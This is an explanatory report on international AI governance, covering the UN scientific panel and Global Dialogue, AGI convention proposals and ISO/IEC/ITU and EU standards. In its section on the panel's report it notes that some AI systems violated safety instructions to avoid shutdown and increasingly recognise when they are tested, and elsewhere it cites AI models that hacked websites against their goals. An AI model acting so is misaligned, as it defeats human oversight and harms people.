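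Security is the easiest part, since ISO already publishes the 27000 series on information security. Alignment is much harder. One participant in the Delphi study could not see what would count as proof of it. Another called "safety" too vague and suggested starting with specific prohibitions, such as on an AI copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The panel acknowledges in its own report that leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. If that is correct, an auditor could certify that a company had followed a procedure, but could not honestly certify that its AGI was safe. A certificate might then give buyers and governments more confidence than the evidence supports.

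### The convention and the agency

A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. States took this approach to climate change, agreeing on a convention in 1992 and on emissions targets for industrialised countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The panel proposed that an AGI convention define levels of risk, with stronger international action at each higher level. Possible measures range from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. States would also agree on red lines that no developer may cross and on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response.

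The convention would affect companies through national laws, including any licensing rules their governments adopted. Standards bodies would have to define measurable criteria for each level of risk. A protocol could also require compliance with a named standard, making it binding in countries that passed laws to apply it. This would solve the main problem with voluntary standards, but only where governments ratified and enforced the treaty. If the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would not cover some of the most capable developers.

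Time is another difficulty. In 2023, the Millennium Project estimated that it would take about ten years to negotiate international agreements, design a governance system and begin to implement it. The panel thought AGI might arrive in half that time. By November 2025, Glenn wanted the whole programme, including an international agency and national licensing, finished within three years. A framework convention is designed to let states agree on general goals quickly, but the protocols that set out their duties can take much longer.

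The panel was more cautious about an agency, asking only for a study of whether one would be feasible, ideally through an expedited process. It thought AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy, the obvious comparison being the IAEA. It had reason to be careful, since the project's own list of models describes an IAEA-like body as probably too static for AGI.

The study would require little from companies and standards bodies beyond evidence, but an agency could require much more. In the design that Delphi participants considered, national governments would license AGI developers and the UN agency would certify the licensing procedures. A developer would have to prove that its system was safe before receiving a licence, and could then face unannounced inspections. Half the respondents gave the highest rating to requiring proof of alignment with agreed principles and standards,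 including those of ISO and IEEE. This arrangement would put ISO and IEEE close to the centre of AGI regulation, but neither has yet written the standards needed for that role.

### What happened to the proposals

Glenn and Todorova discussed the recommendations with members of the Council in New York in September 2025. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that "arrangements are being made" to brief UN members. Annalena Baerbock, the new President of the General Assembly, joined the Council for dinner, where they discussed AGI and a possible AGI working group in the UN's scientific panel. The Assembly had created that panel, which covers AI in general, a month earlier through Resolution 79/325.

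About 40 people then signed the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* from the Club of Rome, an international network concerned with long-term global problems. Most signatories were from the Club or universities. They asked the President's office to distribute the AGI report to member states and brief them on it, and repeated the calls for a special session and a working group. The letter is undated, but Fucsko discussed it in *A Necessary Precaution* in March 2026. Glenn was again among the signatories, none of whom represented a frontier developer.

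The working group did not appear. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council from May, relays an account from Bengio, who had become co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Bengio reported that one group was examining misalignment and related security problems, but that most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights and the environment, and resisted what they considered hypothetical. For example, the panel was willing to mention deception by AI, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence of it. Bengio said the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry.

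Glenn's slides still listed the special session, the working group and a resolution on the agency study as matters for discussion. He also proposed that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, form a committee to write model legislation for licensing AGI. The UN's scientific panel published its first report in July 2026. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists its seven subject areas. None is specifically about AGI, although one covers advances in AI and where they may lead.

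### Whether AGI needs a separate track

Like the scientific panel's members, the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of the technology industry, gives priority to current harms. It argues that talk of AGI makes the industry's present course look inevitable, which gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. The promise of AGI also helps companies attract investment. AI Now believes that warnings about existential risk have much the same effect, because they too portray AI as all-powerful and encourage the United States to treat its development as a race against China.

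One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate. In his view, people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it, so more data centres should be built. He thus appeals to an imagined future system to justify accepting the damage from present ones.

AI Now also doubts that AGI is close. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is dated, as it came well before GPT-6 Astra and its results on ARC-AGI-3. But AI Now's argument about political attention does not depend on the forecast, because a government preparing for AGI could neglect existing harms even if AGI were only two years away.

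The former presidents and Glenn had several reasons for treating AGI separately. The Seoul mandate notes that earlier UN resolutions, the OECD's principles and similar efforts focused on narrower AI. Glenn writes in his Club of Rome article that past technologies were dangerous mainly because people misused them, whereas AGI could also cause harm without human involvement. The panel's report adds that a loss of control might be irreversible, so governments could not wait for a disaster before regulating. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion article, sides with the AGI panel and urges the Secretary-General to make AGI the scientific panel's main focus.

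Irreversibility is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it justifies preparing even if the probability is uncertain. The gap in existing rules is less convincing, since a rule can apply to AGI without mentioning it. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI would cover many systems that someone might call AGI. The two sides also have more in common than the dispute suggests. AI Now worries that a few companies will gain too much power, which is one of the panel's six risks, and outside audits and better security would help with both current and later systems.

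A special session on AGI, though, would take up some of the limited time that diplomats could otherwise spend on surveillance, discrimination or labour. The panel, whose mandate excluded current systems, did not explain how states should divide their attention.

A separate track would also need a boundary between AGI and other AI. In the Delphi study, separate UN divisions for narrow AI and AGI received the lowest rating of the five models. Participants expected the divisions to overlap and compete for responsibilities, and one pointed out that the definitions would keep changing. Glenn has since changed terms as well, dividing AGI into stages in May 2026. The first, "early AGI", equals or surpasses people across diverse cognitive tasks, and some say it already exists. "Mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code and improve itself, might be two to five years away. Certification that began with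 early AGI might apply to products already on sale, whereas no company would need a certificate yet if it began with mid AGI.

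## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI governance

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and civil society together once a year. Neither can make rules. Both cover civilian AI in general, and the resolution that created them does not mention AGI. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but fifteen months later one of its committees split over a Russian draft about the two bodies.

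### From an advisory body to Resolution 79/325

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, more than two years after ICGAI's speakers discussed the plan for one. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network for building AI skills and a global fund to help poorer countries. It did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers.

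In September 2024, states agreed to the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, part of the wider Pact for the Future. They still had to decide who would sit on the panel and what the Dialogue would produce. The UN General Assembly settled these questions on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

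The most significant late change was to the Dialogue's outcome, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Under the previous draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on the priorities for international AI governance. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will consult governments to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact. The final wording commits governments to much less than a declaration, which they could have cited against one another.

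Most speakers at the adoption were pleased, according to the UN account of the meeting. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, wanted fair access to AI, help building capacity and a full part in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. The United States demanded a vote on another resolution at the same meeting but not on this one.

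### How the panel works

The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria and then recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers.

ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel (AP, 2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, whereas the former Assembly presidents' AGI panel had no African member. Most are AI specialists, but the panel also includes a philosopher and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio are the co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country.

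The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected only to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation, but states were voting on the whole list.

The panel summarises existing research and produces one main report a year and shorter briefs on particular topics. It cannot recommend policies or consider military AI. The resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies, so developers decide what to tell it about unreleased models.

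At the report's launch, several journalists asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the UN transcript. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", when governments would receive the report at the Dialogue. However, the Dialogue had no mandate to prescribe anything either.

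Members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel put their names to the same report, which would have been much harder without the restriction on telling governments what to do. But a government can welcome a report of this kind and then ignore it.

Independence from companies is another concern. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the panel's first report did not establish its independence. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, but it does require publication of voluntary donations, which may come from the private sector. An AI company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses its products, provided the donation was public. Publishing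 members' interests as well would let outsiders judge the risk of bias.

### The preliminary report

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The report mainly concerns general-purpose AI and covers subjects including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

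According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel also links chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, true or not, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths.

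Control over AI is highly concentrated. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

The panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before making major decisions, but they may get it too late to act. Independent institutions that could test models and assess their risks are still at an early stage.

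The report's introduction mentions AGI only in a list of what people have meant by "AI" over time. The panel finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which can make the results misleading. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

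That is stronger than Bengio's May account of the members' resistance had suggested, but the summary does not estimate how likely such an outcome is.

Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people with different backgrounds had to agree on them. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. That consensus makes its warnings about control more credible, since sceptical members accepted them. The report's lack of attention to AGI is weak evidence of what individual members think, because some may expect AGI soon but have been unable to persuade the others.

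### How the Dialogue works

The Dialogue meets for up to two days alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

All UN member states may attend, along with international organisations and accredited companies, universities and civil society groups. People cannot attend as private individuals, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In 2026, anyone wanting to comment from the floor in a thematic session had to register in advance. For a role in the thematic discussions, states had to nominate a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative, and other organisations had to nominate somebody senior, according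 to the UN instructions. Organisations with large staffs and travel budgets can meet these conditions more easily. The resolution encourages donors to fund travel for participants from developing countries, but does not guarantee any money.

A summary is much easier to produce than a negotiated text because only the two co-chairs have to approve it. They can also include the views of companies and civil society. Negotiating a declaration among 193 states would probably take months and would exclude non-governmental participants from the final decisions. The disadvantage of a summary is that no government has agreed to its wording, so a government that dislikes a conclusion can dismiss it as the co-chairs' opinion.

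The first Dialogue was a multistakeholder discussion inside a multilateral organisation. The 2027 consultations on common understandings will be between governments, but their co-chairs must take account of what others have contributed.

### The Geneva meeting

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 non-governmental and international organisations also took part.

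The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The UN had consulted governments and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others gave priority to safety. This difference is understandable, because a government without computing power or trained officials can do little about the safety of a model that a company develops abroad.

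Guterres addressed both priorities in his opening speech, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any AI system that children can access and submit to independent oversight. He said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a capacity-building network, and that he would soon propose a global fund for AI. The advisory body had recommended both the network and the fund in 2024.

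Companies took part in the Dialogue but did not have to disclose anything or make commitments. Senior executives had a more prominent role in a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission. ITU's Secretary-General had launched it days earlier with the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the commission as a group of about 44 people that includes heads of state, the heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its priority was the 2.2 billion people still offline, not the control of its corporate members' most capable models.

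Technical bodies influenced the Dialogue mostly by helping to organise it. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat, and the meeting was timed to fit with ITU's AI for Good summit. ITU discussed AI testing and benchmarking at a workshop during that summit, where its standards specialists were already working on the subject.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified after the Dialogue. The first is that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that unequal computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The third is that everyone involved should consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government,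 company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points mentions AGI or sets a safety requirement for frontier models. This gap is notable because safety was one of the four themes and most non-governmental groups had put it first. Governments could agree most easily on the points that required the least from the companies building the most capable systems.

### Criticisms of the Dialogue

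Some of the criticism came before the meeting. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against reducing the Dialogue to "two days of scripted national statements". In April, civil society groups sent the co-chairs a letter of procedural recommendations, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

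Participants met immediately after the Dialogue to discuss how it had gone. They wanted to know more about how the organisers had chosen the agenda and used the written submissions, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They also asked how to include affected communities more than symbolically, and who would pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. Some wanted specific commitments, such as red lines for AI or a principle that people must be able to control it.

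Later that month, experts disagreed about the Dialogue at a closed discussion organised by the Forum for Cooperation on AI, Tanner and colleagues report. More than one saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what it would lead to. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. Marchant and Wallach had used the same comparison in 2015 for their proposed committee.

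The co-chairs set a modest goal. Tammsaar told the opening session that the aim was to understand differences better and look for agreement, not to eliminate differences. López called Geneva "a point of departure". When they met critics after the Dialogue, they accepted that they still had to include more regions, build capacity and turn the discussion into institutional work before 2027. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an AI debate before. If so, the meeting widened participation, but that doesn't resolve the complaint about how much influence the new participants had.

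### What governments want from the UN

The United States objected to the panel in February, partly because it considered the selection of members opaque. Its main objection was that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", in the words of Lauren Lovelace of the US mission, quoted by AP. She argued that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote surveillance. The United States preferred to work with "like-minded nations" and speed up innovation. It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

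This objection is exaggerated as a criticism of the panel itself, because a body that may not make recommendations cannot dictate policy. It makes more sense as a warning about the next steps, since the common understandings of 2027 could become the basis for firmer rules. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the Secretary-General has considerable discretion over the list he sends to the Assembly.

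The EU wants the UN to provide a credible, independent scientific baseline. In Geneva, its representative also warned against a race to the bottom. The EU already has binding rules for general-purpose AI, so it has an interest in preventing other countries from attracting companies with weaker rules.

Developing countries want both a say in the rules and the means to use AI themselves. In its 2025 statement, the Group of 77 emphasised sovereignty, fairness and capacity-building, and treated AI as a way to improve health, education and public services. The two aims can conflict when money is short, because a government may have to choose between buying computing power and training people to test AI systems.

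China presents itself as an ally of these countries. It supported the panel's appointment in February, and at a Security Council meeting in September its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China also wants its own organisation.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

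China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. At the next Shanghai conference, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO. Chinese officials expect to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and build their own AI capabilities. Like the Dialogue, it concerns AI in general.

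This would make WAICO a rival to the UN's capacity-building work, even though China supports both. A government that wants computing power or training might get them sooner from China than from a UN fund that has no donors yet. WAICO would be a less obvious rival on safety. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They also suggested that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open AI models than through diplomacy.

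The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Some of the experts feared that the two groups would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Countries can take part in more than one forum. El Salvador, for example, joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador opened the UN Dialogue as co-chair.

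### The Bridgetown summit

Interest in AI safety grew quickly after the Geneva meeting. In September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, up from nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gives these figures in an interview with Goldberg for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He attributes much of the concern to incidents in which AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them.

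The UN and Barbados responded with a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Ministers, AI companies and members of the scientific panel took part, and the panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. Gill wanted the summit to consider risks in countries that only use AI as well as risks from the most advanced laboratories. He said that high-income countries had 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries had six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. An AI agent could therefore attack a bank in a country that has almost nobody to investigate.

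Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year" for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The call issued at the close of the summit was only for states to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

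The proposed framework would have independent testers examine advanced models and countries report serious incidents to one another. It would also connect national safety standards without imposing a single set of rules. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the summit produced no binding agreement or firm funding pledges. Guterres hoped for initial commitments of about three billion dollars to the capacity-building fund, but the closing declaration named no donors. There was also no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China.

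Without those two countries, the framework could still help other countries use the same terms and compare their tests. But it could not give testers access to most frontier models, since almost all the companies that build them are American or Chinese. Cross-border reporting would also be less useful without the governments closest to these companies. The proposals concern AI risks in general and set no separate rules for AGI, although Guterres mentioned developers' warnings about existential risk.

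Some speakers suggested ways to put pressure on developers without waiting for the developers' home governments to act. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She also wanted buyers to have the right to switch off any system they purchase. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept security principles before they can sell in a market. These ideas rely on purchasing power, like the procurement rules that Wallach and Marchant favoured. A company could refuse Barbados's conditions and lose little business, but would find it harder to refuse the same conditions from the EU or a large group of smaller countries.

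### The vote on the Russian draft

The day after the summit, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on supporting the work of the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Brazil, India and China were among the supporters.

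The draft confirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also opposes letting a small group of countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media.

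Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had objected mainly to the parts on sharing technology and assisting development. He accused them of using pretexts to delay important decisions. The Russian reports rely on his account, so they are weak evidence of why 57 states voted against the draft. Many of its themes also appear in Resolution 79/325, which those governments had accepted. The governments may have disliked the new language on monopolies and technology, distrusted the sponsors, or seen no need to reopen a text that had taken almost a year to agree.

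European governments had voted for the panel's members in February, so a vote against this draft does not necessarily mean that they oppose the panel. But the result shows how differently governments can interpret the same general aims. In July the co-chairs described wider access to technology as an area of emerging agreement. In November, when governments voted on wording about access and monopolies, fewer than half of the UN's members supported it.

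The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December. Every UN member belongs to the Second Committee, so the Assembly's vote would normally be similar to the committee's. Even a large majority in the Assembly would not oblige any company to share technology.

The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs will have to seek common understandings among the governments that divided over the Russian draft. Governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue when they review the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

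## International AI standards at ISO, IEC and ITU

While governments at the UN struggled to agree on more than general aims, engineers and officials were already writing detailed technical standards for AI at ISO, IEC and ITU. ISO and IEC do much of this work in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, and ITU writes its own standards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau, called standards the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Most of this work concerns AI in general, and the three bodies address AGI only indirectly, through new projects on testing powerful models and managing their risks.

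### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC now share a single set of procedures for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026). National standards bodies, one per country, cast the votes. A country that commits to a committee's work becomes a participating member, or P-member, of that committee.

| Stage | What happens | Default time for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, committee or partner organisation proposes a standard, with a draft or outline | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting approve, and at least five (four in small committees) nominate experts |
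| Preparation | Experts in a working group write a draft | None set | The experts reach consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise | 8 weeks for each draft | The chair judges that there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry |
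| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish the standard | Up to 6 weeks | None |

In October 2024, SC 42 asked for a 12-week vote on whether to develop a standard way of describing machine learning models. In the resolution, reproduced by India's national standards body, BIS, SC 42 named the working group that would draft the standard and supported a Chinese expert, Wanzhong Ma, as editor.

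With a single committee draft, the votes and consultations take 38 weeks in total. Most of the remaining time goes on writing the text and answering comments, since the committee must respond to every one. Training slides in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* give 24 months as the usual time to reach the enquiry and up to 36 months to publication. The shortest route, which goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry, can take nine months. If a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, the chief executive's office cancels it, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. Once published, a first edition can stand for five years before the committee must review it.

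These rules allow consensus without unanimity. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. If 40 countries vote at the enquiry stage, defeating the draft on the second condition takes 11 votes against, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. This makes agreement easier than in a UN body that decides by consensus. But the standard is voluntary, so companies in countries that voted against it can ignore it.

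Trade law limits governments' freedom to ignore international standards a little. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate a product are generally expected to start from the relevant international standard if one exists. A voluntary ISO standard can therefore become part of national law.

Committees also have faster options. For a subject that is still developing, they can issue a technical specification, which needs a two-thirds vote but no enquiry. For an urgent need, they can issue a publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority and can be a document that an outside organisation has already written. It expires within six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. These options suit AI better than a full standard does, but fewer countries examine the text, and the rules allow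 competing specifications on the same subject.

ITU study groups can approve most technical recommendations after a four-week comment period if nobody objects, though writing the draft may still take years.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can adopt it.

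The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks of the AI systems involved, including possible effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to address those risks. An annex lists possible measures for areas such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it omits. It must then monitor the results, audit itself, report to senior management and correct any problems.

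Independent certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, certify organisations. They read an organisation's documents, interview its staff and check samples of its records. Accreditation bodies check whether the certifiers are competent. Singapore has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*. A certificate shows that, at the time of the audit, the organisation had a management system that met the standard and was following it.

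The certificate shows very little about what a model can do. The standard sets no minimum test score or limit on acceptable risk, and it doesn't list forbidden abilities. A frontier developer and a furniture shop that uses a customer service chatbot could hold the same certificate. If the developer's managers decided to release a model that could help hackers, the auditors would check whether the managers had followed their own procedure and recorded the decision, but wouldn't test the model to see whether the decision was right. The certificate might also cover only the company's commercial services and leave out the laboratory where it trains new models.

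Management standards in general have this limitation, but 42001 is still useful. An organisation that knows who is responsible for each system and keeps records of its decisions is easier to investigate after an accident. It could also meet stricter testing rules more easily if a government introduced them.

### The Seoul Statement and the standards exchange

In September 2024, governments at the UN proposed an AI standards exchange in the Global Digital Compact. The following month, ISO, IEC and ITU announced an AI standards summit for December 2025, according to *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024), an announcement by ANSI, the US member of ISO. The three bodies issued the Seoul Statement when the summit opened. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* traces the statement to a 2024 UN recommendation.

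ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. The organisations will consider the social setting in which people use AI as well as its technical performance. They will try to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other, and will strengthen an inclusive community of people who write and apply standards. Finally, they will work with governments and companies on training and other capacity-building.

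The statement has no deadlines, budget or measures of progress, and it does not mention AGI or frontier models. It commits the three organisations but not the national bodies that vote on ISO and IEC standards, so a national body could vote against a human rights requirement without breaking any promise of its own.

ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU later counted about 270 participants from 49 countries. The lower count matters because wider participation was one of the commitments. According to the Council of Europe, South Korea's prime minister opened the summit, and participants included representatives of the UN, the World Trade Organization, the World Bank, civil society and universities.

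ITU set up the standards exchange, an online database, with ISO and IEC and in partnership with IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub, and opened it in July 2025. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* listed over 700 standards and technical reports in the database, and ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870. Users can search by industry, application and the human activity that an AI system automates.

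Part of this growth comes from listing documents that already existed. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association added 32 standards and 24 reports in early 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *TTA, 국내 AI 표준 56건 ITU 데이터베이스 등재*. The total also includes unfinished drafts, so it is a poor measure of how many standards companies use. The database does collect existing rules in one place, which is one of the jobs Wallach and Marchant wanted a coordinating committee to do. But a developer who finds two standards on the same subject still has to work out whether they conflict, and no one is responsible for resolving conflicts.

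ITU has produced more concrete results on testing. In March 2025 it adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its supporters describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. The recommendation came months before the Seoul Statement, so it was not a result of the statement. In July 2026 ITU hosted the launch of an initiative to turn the recommendation into a shared testing system. It also started focus groups on AI in robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told ITPro that "standards don't solve everything", and by the following summer he was saying that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world.

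### European standards under a deadline

The European Union has tried to have technical standards written to a legislative timetable. Its AI Act sets requirements for companies with "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. The Act states these requirements in general terms. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's final text, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, to supply the technical detail. The request covered subjects including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

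The standards were due by 30 April 2025. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their methods are good enough.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including permission to publish some standards without a final vote if the enquiry had gone well. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

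The Council of the EU approved postponing the high-risk AI obligations on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before many of them were due to begin. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems that serve as safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

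Missing standards were a major reason for the delay. The new timetable is meant to ensure that they are ready before enforcement begins, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. In Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), Andres Ojaver, a data protection consultant who lectures at Tallinn University of Technology, says another reason was that some member states were still setting up the authorities that will enforce the law.

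Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus changed little of substance and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, the committees will have the same trouble in 2027, because they cannot remove a requirement that lawmakers have kept. But her criticism does not show that lighter duties would have produced standards on time. Even with a modest duty to avoid discrimination, someone has to decide which groups to compare, what data to use and how large a difference is acceptable.

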